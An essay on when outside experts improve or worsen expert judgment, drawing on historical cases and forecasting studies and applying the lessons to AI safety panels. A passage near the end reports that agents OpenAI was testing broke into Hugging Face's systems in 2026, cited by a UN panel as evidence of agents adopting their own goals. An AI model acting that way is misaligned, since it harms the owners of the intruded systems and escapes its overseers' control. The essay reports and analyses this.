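The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Earlier flights had returned with damaged rings, and NASA managers had come to regard the damage as tolerable. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

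The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster. He had no experience of rockets, but he had spent his career interpreting physical evidence. At a public hearing he squeezed a piece of the shuttle's O-ring rubber in a clamp, put it in iced water, and showed that it was slow to spring back. The idea that cold was to blame came from people close to NASA, through another commissioner, but Feynman contributed a test that anyone could understand and that managers could not explain away.

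The flight records support him. Rings suffered heat damage on all four flights with the joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. Choosing the temperature cutoff after the accident can make the pattern look stronger than it is, but the engineers also had a physical reason to expect more damage in the cold. The evening before the launch, they had left out the undamaged flights, which hid the pattern, and a statistician who knew nothing about rockets might have noticed the omission.

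Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, and working engineers said about 1 in 100. He sided with the engineers. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The second was Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights for which there were pictures, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the request.

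The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this pattern. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA's staff had not broken their rules in 1986. Each flight that returned safely with damaged O-rings had widened the range of damage they considered normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. To show this, she had to learn enough about the joint to follow years of engineering documents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board brought her onto its staff. Its 2003 report compared the two accidents and gave NASA's organisational culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the loss of Columbia.

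The independent evidence covers only part of that judgment. Investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres wide, which established the physical cause without relying on sociology. Vaughan's explanation of why NASA had ignored the danger has some support because she published it seven years before NASA ignored a known danger again. Whether the judgment made flights safer is harder to tell. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss, but the chance of that would have been about 80 per cent even if every flight had carried a 1 in 100 risk of loss.

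Feynman and Vaughan both got a hearing after the accidents, when an inquiry could demand documents and the shuttle's managers no longer had the benefit of the doubt. Neither case shows that an outsider would have stopped a launch, and before Challenger flew, the people with the best judgment were Morton Thiokol's own engineers.

### South Africa and AIDS drugs

In 2000, South African president Thabo Mbeki, who had warned parliament about the drug AZT, invited scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS onto an advisory panel. By then, trials had shown that a short course of AZT roughly halved the risk that a mother would pass HIV to her baby. The government still held back from providing such drugs widely.

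In *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* (2007), the sociologist Martin Weinel applied Collins and Evans's categories to the dispute. Without regular contact with HIV researchers, Mbeki mistook a question they had largely settled for an open controversy. As president, he could act on that mistake against his own officials' advice.

The independent evidence is strong in this case. Trials had measured the effect of antiretroviral drugs before President Mbeki spoke. Harvard researchers led by Pride Chigwedere later compared the number of people South Africa treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number it could feasibly have treated. They estimated that the delay led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives and to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The figures depend on how quickly the treatment programme could have grown, and a different president would also have faced shortages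 of money and staff. Even a much smaller estimate would make this the worst outcome of the seven cases.

Peter Duesberg, one of Mbeki's panellists, was a distinguished specialist in the family of viruses that includes HIV, and his arguments against the accepted view carried weight with people who didn't follow the field. An official with only a list of qualifications to go by might well have picked him. South African activists in the Treatment Action Campaign, many of whom had no scientific training, learned the trial evidence and used it in court. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make the drug nevirapine available to pregnant women with HIV. The activists had better judgment than Duesberg on this question because they relied on the research community he had broken with.

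### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders see the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts and write competing assessments of Soviet forces. This was worth trying because the agency had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. Two panels assessed narrow technical subjects, air defence and missile accuracy. The third, now usually called Team B, examined Soviet aims.

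Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union, and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The organisers deliberately chose people more pessimistic than the CIA. The team argued that the CIA's analysts counted weapons and neglected what Soviet leaders wanted, which the team believed was the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

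Once the report was public, Anne Hessing Cahn, a scholar of arms control, compared its forecasts with what happened. The panel had expected the Soviet Union to build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was about 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might already be able to. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence counted as a warning and could never have reassured the panel.

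The CIA later concluded that its own estimates from the period had also been too high, so the outsiders had pushed the agency further in the direction of its existing error. Pipes continued to defend the panel's reading of Soviet aims, which is harder to check than a count of bombers. The panel's members had deep experience of Russia and defence and full access to the evidence, but this didn't prevent the way they were selected from skewing their judgment.

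AI bodies could easily repeat this. AI developers and safety researchers differ in how worried they are about AI, so an organiser's choice of members could skew a body's judgment even if every member were qualified.

### Behavioural scientists and COVID-19

Britain's pandemic advisory system gave outsiders an official role. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) relied mainly on medical scientists and epidemic modellers, and a separate group of behavioural scientists, SPI-B, reported to it.

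In early March 2020, senior UK officials worried that if the government imposed restrictions too soon, people would tire of them just as the epidemic peaked. This idea had not come from SPI-B, the government's behavioural science advisory group, whose members said so publicly. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking to see the evidence. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its 2025 report on core decision-making, found that the idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science and had done harm.

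Mobile phone data supports the critics, showing that people stayed at home in very large numbers that spring. The harm done by the mistake is less certain. The inquiry cited a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. Worry about fatigue explains only part of that week's delay. The modellers and doctors also underestimated how far the epidemic had advanced, which was an error within their own field.

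SPI-B had contributory expertise in the subject in dispute, and the government had recognised that expertise. But the group mostly answered questions from others, so a mistaken assumption that nobody asked about could go unexamined. A social scientist on an AI body may be in the same position if engineers decide which questions count as social. Giving social scientists the draft advice to read, rather than a list of questions, would help.

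### Whether the kind of expertise predicts the result

Collins and Evans's categories suggest that outsiders are likely to improve a judgment if they have relevant contributory expertise, or enough interactional expertise to follow the specialists, and are otherwise likely to add little or do harm.

| Outsiders | What they brought | Independent evidence on their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cumbrian farmers | Contributory expertise in hill farming | Right about sheep, partly right about Sellafield |
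| AIDS activists | Interactional expertise, and experience as patients | Support from some biostatisticians, but no measured gain |
| Feynman | Referred expertise from physics | Flight records and the later loss rate agree with him |
| Vaughan | Interactional expertise in the shuttle, contributory expertise in sociology | The pattern she described recurred |
| Mbeki | Neither kind | Drug trials contradict him |
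| Team B | Contributory expertise in Russian history and defence | Bomber forecast about twice the real figure |
| British behavioural scientists | Contributory expertise in behaviour | People complied, as the group had thought possible |

The pattern fits five cases fairly well, but not Feynman or Team B. Feynman improved the judgment with neither kind of expertise in rockets. The members of Team B made the judgment worse, although they had plenty of relevant experience.

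Both outcomes are easy to explain in hindsight. Feynman could draw on the engineers' knowledge, and his physics was close enough to the problem to be useful. Pipes knew the history of tsarist Russia, which isn't the same as knowing how many bombers a Soviet factory can build. But anyone could also have explained the opposite results. Collins and Evans call a version of this problem the "expert's regress", because people can identify the real experts only with hindsight, and they developed their categories to escape it.

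The five cases that fit the theory also support it less than they seem to. Collins and Evans used the farmers and the AIDS activists to illustrate their categories when they first proposed them, so those cases can't also test the theory. Weinel, who has written with both of them, chose Mbeki as an example of what the theory warns against. Without these three cases, four remain, of which two fit the theory and two don't.

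Whether scientists listened to outsiders depended on more than the outsiders' skill. Collins and Evans mention the stage magicians whom scientists brought in to examine claims about the paranormal and the biologist Jacques Benveniste's claim that water keeps a memory of substances dissolved in it. Neither the magicians' skill in deception nor the farmers' skill with sheep was certified, but scientists welcomed the magicians and ignored the farmers. One likely reason is that most scientists already thought the claims the magicians examined were false. Collins and Evans are torn between seeing the magicians as a sensible source of special skill and seeing them as a way for scientists to avoid doing the experiments.

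Two other differences seem to matter more than the kind of expertise, although this too is a hindsight judgment from only seven cases. Outsiders did better when somebody could check what they said. Feynman's rubber failed in front of an audience, and the farmers' warning about the fences came true during the trial. But nobody in 1976 could have shown that the Soviet Union lacked a secret submarine detector. Outsiders also did worse when the person who chose them already knew what they would conclude, as with Team B and several members of Mbeki's panel.

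An AI safety body could apply both points by choosing outside reviewers before it knows their opinion of the model, and by asking each one to write down, before a test, what result would show they were wrong. A reviewer who can't name such a result may still be worth hearing on values, but is a poor guide to what the model can do.

### The cases people remember

These seven cases are not a random sample. Writers on expertise return repeatedly to the same few successes. *The science of the lambs*, a retelling of the Cumbrian story, appears next to a chapter on the AIDS activists in the same book. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review in Times Higher Education, notes that a collection of much less famous studies of local environmental problems seemed to take the farmers as its model. According to the review, local people in those studies usually had great difficulty with the science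 and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

Cases in which outsiders were right are more likely to be recorded, because a farmer who turns out to know more than the ministry makes a good story. People rarely write books about a committee that listened politely to an outsider who proved to be wrong. Failures are recorded mainly when they are disasters, as in South Africa, or when somebody later opens a secret archive. The many cases in which outsiders made no difference leave hardly any record.

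The selection also affects the specialists' record. For every forecast like the three-week ban there may be hundreds of routine ones that were right, and no sociologist interviewed the farmers affected by those. A fair count would start from a list of every time an outsider challenged a particular body, compiled before anyone knew who was right. Advisory committee minutes would be a good place to begin, since they sometimes record objections that came to nothing.

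## Measured comparisons of insiders and outsiders

Some central banks publish every member's vote, including those at routine meetings. Grant competitions, innovation contests and forecasting tournaments keep similarly complete records, and researchers have used them to compare people close to a subject with people further from it. Only the forecasting studies concern AI, so applying the other findings to AI safety bodies is an inference.

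### Votes at the Bank of England

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets Britain's interest rate. Five of its nine members are internal, meaning they are executives of the Bank. The Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints the other four from outside, and most of these external members work part-time. All nine receive the same staff briefings, discuss them and then vote.

Besley, Meads and Surico (2007), in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, studied 971 votes that 19 members cast at 122 meetings. For each member, they estimated how the preferred interest rate changed with the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation and economic output. Individual members differed, but internal and external members as groups responded similarly to the forecasts. However, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, in *Preference Heterogeneity in Monetary Policy Committees*, found that external members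 reacted more strongly to unemployment. Neither result shows who voted correctly, since members who all trust the same mistaken forecast will vote alike.

Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, tried to measure who was right, using votes from 142 meetings between 1997 and 2009 by 13 internal and 14 external members. Nearly every vote came down to two interest rates, and they assumed that one of the two suited the economy better. Nobody can observe which one, so they inferred it from the pattern of votes and from what financial markets had expected. A member who simply dislikes inflation will vote for the higher rate more often at all kinds of meetings, while a member with good judgment will do so more often when the higher rate is right and less often when it is wrong. This difference let them estimate judgment and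 preference separately.

Internal members had better judgment by this measure. The table gives the chance of a correct decision when the prior evidence is evenly balanced. The figure for a single external member was calculated from the published estimates.

| Who decides | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| One external member | about 81% |
| One internal member | about 90% |
| Nine external members | about 95% |
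| Five internal members | about 99% |

Adding four more internal members to a committee of five gained at most another 1 to 3 points. A committee of people with little background in monetary policy would need about 30 members to match the five.

People sometimes defend external members as a balance to the Bank's executives, who worry more about inflation. In the simulations, this balance helped when the evidence already favoured a higher rate and hurt when it favoured a lower one, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. An AI panel that balances alarmed members with relaxed ones may likewise gain less than its organisers hope.

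A serious weakness of the method is that it infers the right answer from the votes. In the summer of 2008, the external member David Blanchflower repeatedly cast the only vote for a rate cut, and the Bank cut its rate sharply that autumn as the recession deepened. Because the method relies mainly on the majority's votes, it would tend to count his dissents as mistakes. The simulations also assume that members make mistakes independently. If five executives rely on the same economic model, they will often be wrong together, and the 99 per cent figure is too high.

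Hansen and colleagues could not tell whether internal members did better because of their careers or because they work full-time and direct the Bank's staff. Members' education and age made no significant difference. Most external members have been economists too, so the comparison has little bearing on whether engineers judge better than sociologists. It is more relevant to the choice between full-time staff, as at the British institute, and part-time experts, as on the EU's panel, and it favours full-time staff.

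### Grant reviewers near and far

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment conducted within a real grant competition. An American medical school invited short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's researchers and gave each of them 15 proposals, chosen at random, to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Some reviewers worked on these diseases and others had never published on them, but all were accomplished scientists, averaging 101 publications. The reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

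The researchers measured a reviewer's distance from a proposal by comparing the standard keywords that librarians assign to medical papers. The most distant reviewers scored a proposal about one point higher than the closest ones, or 0.86 points in the strictest analysis. That is a large effect, given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. If only the closest reviewers had scored the proposals, each proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

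Specialists were therefore harsher. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws, while its merits are plain to everyone. They looked for signs that reviewers were protecting their own careers and found none. The experiment measured how scores change with a reviewer's distance from the topic, but it could not measure accuracy. Nobody knows which proposals deserved the money, so the specialists may have been too harsh.

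Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most unusual proposals, and reviewers from distant fields did so as much as those from closer ones. Bringing in people from other fields did not reduce the dislike of novelty, at least when those people were accomplished scientists at the same school.

Averaging more scores would not remove either tendency. If distant reviewers tend to give 6.3 to a proposal that close reviewers give 5.2, adding more distant reviewers will make the average more stable around 6.3, which may be wrong. If AI panels behave the same way, members from other fields would be more likely to accept a company's argument that its model is safe, and the company would have a reason to prefer them.

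### Contests with outside solvers

Outsiders do better when somebody can check their answers. On the website InnoCentive, companies post scientific problems and offer prizes for solutions. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 problems posted there by the laboratories of 26 firms. Outsiders solved 49 of them, although in most cases the firms' own scientists had already tried and failed.

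The researchers surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked how far the problem lay from the solver's own field, on a scale from 1 (inside) to 7 (outside). Each step further from the solver's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, after they allowed for the hours people spent and for who had chosen to enter. Women, whom they treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment, also won more often than men, but only seven of the winners who replied were women.

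The effect of distance is uncertain. It was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded the 36 solvers who had worked in teams. The solvers also rated for themselves how far each problem was from their field, and solving a problem may have made them remember it as more distant. The paper discloses that Lakhani joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board after the analysis.

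The winners were specialists who brought solutions from elsewhere, which Collins and Evans might describe as referred expertise. Of all the solvers who replied, 65 per cent had doctorates. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or someone else had already developed.

The contest format also favoured outsiders. Firms had already tried the obvious ideas from their own field, so another specialist in that field had less to add. They could judge each entry against written criteria, and a bad one took little more than the time to read it. Of 993 people who submitted solutions, only 59 won anything. Red teaming is similar, because one successful attack is enough and failed ones do no harm. An advisory panel is different, because a member with a bad idea may persuade the others.

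### Two opposite mistakes about AI

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Few of them specialize in AI or biology, so comparing their forecasts with those of experts in these fields is a fairly direct test of whether knowing a field helps people predict developments in it.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four questions about AI.

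| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Specialists gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent. The specialists look much better, but the four outcomes are hardly independent tests, since one mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress would make every forecast less accurate.

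Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both subjects, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. They may just have been more optimistic about their own fields, and AI happened to progress faster than the superforecasters expected.

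Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that every trend would continue, or another that nothing would change. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so it did not help to identify whom to trust about the distant future.

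The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most people in both groups said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

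The mistake matters because the experts' risk estimates depended on how well AI did on the test. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached that level. They expected this to happen in the 2030s, but it already had, so by their own reasoning the higher figure already applied.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial in which novices tried to complete three virology tasks with or without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were known, what share of each group would succeed.

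| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the AI group's success the most, by about 35 percentage points. The superforecasters overestimated it by about 11, with the biosecurity experts in between. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but the order of the three groups held in more than three-quarters of statistical resamplings.

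The virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed, perhaps because the tasks had long been routine for virologists. They thought AI would raise the success rate by about 10 percentage points, while superforecasters thought it would add about 8. These figures are differences between medians, so they only roughly reflect what each person expected. The superforecasters may have had a better idea of how often people fail at unfamiliar tasks.

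Specialists underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The direction of the error depends on whether the question is about a model's score or about what people do with the model, so an organiser can't correct for it by assuming that experts are always too cautious or always too alarmed.

### More recent forecasts

People have adjusted their forecasts since 2022, and the superforecasters have adjusted more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question concerned METR's estimate of the longest software task a model can complete with 80 per cent success. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the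 public 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, already above the public's forecast and just below the other two.

Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. Their median year for a model that succeeds on eight-hour tasks is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. They also expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour. In 2022 the experts expected more of AI than the superforecasters did, so an organiser who chose experts that year for their faster forecasts would now have to choose superforecasters.

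The question about general intelligence is also oddly framed. Respondents predict when most of the survey's own panel will agree that such AI exists, so their answers are partly predictions about other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after a reader found an error in how it had handled a question framed this way.

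Forecasts over a shorter period have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for several benchmarks with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, people predicted 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, a computer security test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. AISI has also repeatedly underestimated AI's progress in computer security.

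An adviser who updates every few months will therefore probably make smaller mistakes than one who relies on a three-year-old view, whatever their professional backgrounds. But a body that sees only the median forecast will miss a lot of disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the overall forecasts for a hard programming benchmark were low, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 per cent by 2030.

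### How a worse forecaster can improve an average

In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, so combining the forecasts helped far more than choosing the right group would have.

Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a panel's members each estimate a number, and the panel uses their average. Then:

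panel's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their answers

The variance is the average squared difference between the members' answers and the panel's average. The formula comes from splitting each member's error into two parts: the difference between the member's answer and the panel's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum gives both parts squared, plus twice their product. The product averages to zero across the members because their differences from the panel's average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the panel's squared error.

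Suppose the true number is 16 and two insiders say 10 and 12. Their average is 11, which is 5 too low, so the panel's squared error is 25. The table shows what happens when one of two possible outsiders joins the panel.

| Answers | Panel's average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 11 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| 10, 12 and 23 | 15 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 1 |
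| 10, 12 and 8 | 10 | 38.7 | 2.7 | 36 |

The outsider who says 23 is off by 7, more than either insider, but adding that answer almost eliminates the panel's error. The outsider who says 8 is about as inaccurate but makes the panel worse, because that answer is wrong in the same direction as the insiders' answers. Any third answer between 11 and 41 would have improved this panel. Even 40, which is very far from the truth, would have helped slightly.

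The outsider improved the average only because both insiders were too low. If the insiders had said 14 and 18, their average would have been exactly right, and adding the outsider's 23 would have raised the squared error from 0 to 5.4. Organisers don't know the true answer when they appoint people, so they can't look for someone whose mistakes will cancel the insiders'. But they may have some idea whether the insiders tend to make the same mistakes, which is what they need to know.

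In a hypothetical panel, each insider's estimates are typically off by 4, which gives an expected squared error of 16. The outsider's estimates are typically off by 6, which gives 36, and the outsider's errors are unrelated to the insiders'. Nobody's estimates are too high or too low on average. The next table shows the panel's expected squared error when the insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained together or use the same data, and when their errors are unrelated.

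| Panel | Insiders' errors correlated | Insiders' errors unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Six insiders | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Five insiders and one outsider | 7.7 | 3.2 |

When the insiders share errors, adding a sixth insider barely helps, while adding the much less accurate outsider helps a good deal. When they don't, the sixth insider is the better choice. The case for outsiders therefore depends heavily on how similar the insiders' mistakes are. A body could measure this by keeping members' individual forecasts and checking whether they tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. The Bank of England studies can't show how similar members' errors are, because Hansen and colleagues had to assume that the errors were unrelated.

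The forecasts of the novice trial show the limits of combining different kinds of forecasters. The median superforecaster, biosecurity expert and virologist all gave a figure well above the true one for the group with AI. Their medians were 16, 40 and a number in between, so any average of them would also have been too high. Adding virologists to a panel of superforecasters would have made it less accurate, though more diverse. The panel needed people who expected almost no beginners to succeed, and few in any of the three groups did.

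### Whether diversity beats ability

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, agents search for the highest value on a large ring of positions, each with a random value. Each agent has its own three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. This agent looks 3 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 7 and 12, and repeats these steps until none leads to a higher value. The next agent starts from that position.

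Hong and Page ranked the agents by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team usually found higher values. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places, while an agent on the random team could usually find a higher value. Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a random team beats the best individuals. Jeppesen and Lakhani used this work to explain why a problem that has defeated one field may be easy for another.

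The mathematician Abigail Thompson disputed the claim in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that whenever the search is stuck below the best answer, at least one agent in the pool can improve on the current answer. A large enough random team will include all the kinds of agent needed, so it must eventually find the best answer. The pool also contains many identical agents, so the team of "best" agents consists of copies of the single best one. Thompson concluded that the theorem shows little more than that one person who sometimes gets stuck will do worse than a team that by assumption never does. She also objected to using it as mathematical proof that diverse groups are better in real life.

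Her criticism seems right about the theorem. The simulation is harder to dismiss, because its ten best agents were different from one another, but its result depends on the ring being random. In such a landscape, an agent can't use the values in one place to predict the values nearby, so there is little for an expert to learn. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues made the landscape less random and found that teams of the best agents could then win. Growing cells and securing networks presumably resemble the smoother landscapes, since people get better at them with practice.

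The model also makes a better answer easy to recognise. Every agent can see that 80 is higher than 75, so no one has to persuade anyone. InnoCentive's firms were in nearly the same position because they had criteria to test each solution against. So is a red team, which can see whether its attack worked. A panel judging whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a virus has no such number, so an outsider with the right answer still has to convince people who think it is wrong.

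### Panels that discuss and panels that look for faults

The formula for averages always holds for a panel that averages its members' answers, but most panels talk until they agree on a text. In the earlier example, the members answered 10, 12 and 23, and the truth was 16. If the insiders talk the outsider down from 23 to 14, the outsider becomes the panel's most accurate member, only 2 away from the truth. But the panel's average falls from 15 to 12, and its squared error rises from 1 to 16.

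Jan Lorenz and colleagues, in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), asked 144 students to estimate facts such as crime figures, and let some of them see other people's answers before revising their own. The answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Agreement among a panel's members is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of an epidemic also converged after Parry and colleagues told them the novice trial's results and what others had predicted. The trial results were real evidence, so some of that agreement was probably justified, but nobody can separate their effect from the effect of seeing other people's predictions.

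Discussion also lets members learn from each other's reasons, which averaging can't do. If the outsider said 23 because they had counted something the insiders forgot, explaining this could move everyone to 16. A panel can get the benefits of both averaging and discussion by collecting written estimates with reasons before and after the meeting. The later estimates can differ from the panel's final text. At the Bank of England, members' assessments still differed after they had discussed the economy at length, so their votes contained information that the discussion had not brought out. Hansen and colleagues take this as a reason to give every member a vote instead of having the others advise one decision-maker.

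Averaging is little use when a panel has to find a fact, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's network test. Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a fault like that. If they look for different things, so that their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 89 per cent. If they all have the same training and check the same things, it may be hardly more than 20 per cent. This is a stronger argument for mixing professions than the formula for averages offers, because only one reviewer has to find the fault.

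That person still has to speak up. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students information about candidates in an imaginary student election. Taken together, the facts favoured one candidate, but each student received only some of that candidate's good points. The groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew and usually chose somebody else. A virologist on a panel of engineers is in much the same position as a student who had a fact nobody else had. The chair could ask each reviewer for a written list of faults before the first meeting, then have the panel discuss every item that appears on only one list.

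## Independence from the companies being judged

Reviewers have to report the faults they notice, which is harder when the company at fault pays their salary. Most panels avoid this problem by choosing people who work elsewhere, but AI bodies can't easily do this. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, so nearly all the people with contributory expertise in those models work for the companies being judged.

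Relaxing conflict-of-interest rules to get this expertise can damage a body's credibility even if its conclusions are right. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, wrote its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* for the panels it sets up, out of concern that allegations of a conflict can undermine a report no matter how competent the panel is.

How much strict independence rules limit recruitment depends on a body's job. The UN received more than 2,600 applications for the 40 seats on its scientific panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. It could surely have filled the panel without anybody from an AI company, and if Collins and Evans are right, advisers need to understand the builders' work more than they need to have done it. A testing team has less choice, because it needs someone who has recently got the best out of a similar model.

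### Rules for scientific panels

The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider, which rules out the providers' employees and contractors. Under the European Commission's call for candidates, a member who stops meeting the independence requirements can lose their seat. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants for the panel's two-year term, so if a member takes a job with a provider, the Commission can appoint a replacement without starting a new competition.

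The UN allows company employees to serve on its AI panel. Members sit in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists all four: Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce; and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

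Oweke's count leaves out companies based elsewhere. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own language models, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI company. Counting both men raises the share from 10 to 15 per cent. Several of the professors have also founded smaller firms.

No member of the UN Scientific Panel on AI lists a post at OpenAI, whose agents were the subject of the panel's first special report. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents the incident as evidence that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Members who work for OpenAI's rivals might have a reason to judge the company harshly, while Microsoft,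 a major investor in OpenAI, would have a reason to want leniency. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their employers can't give them instructions, but the members keep their salaries, shares and career prospects.

The UN could have chosen a stricter rule, but each added independence requirement excludes more of the people governments already trust. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a central committee of experts without direct ties to industry or government. Read strictly, that would also have excluded Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee for the Japanese government, and perhaps Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, who advises the Canadian government.

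Governments could not agree on how independent the panel should be from them. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted some government guidance on the panel's administration and a larger role in nominations, which richer countries opposed. Most negotiators agreed that technology companies should not influence the panel. But the resolution they adopted did not specify how the panel would make its rules. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has a plenary of member states that decides its conflict-of-interest policy.

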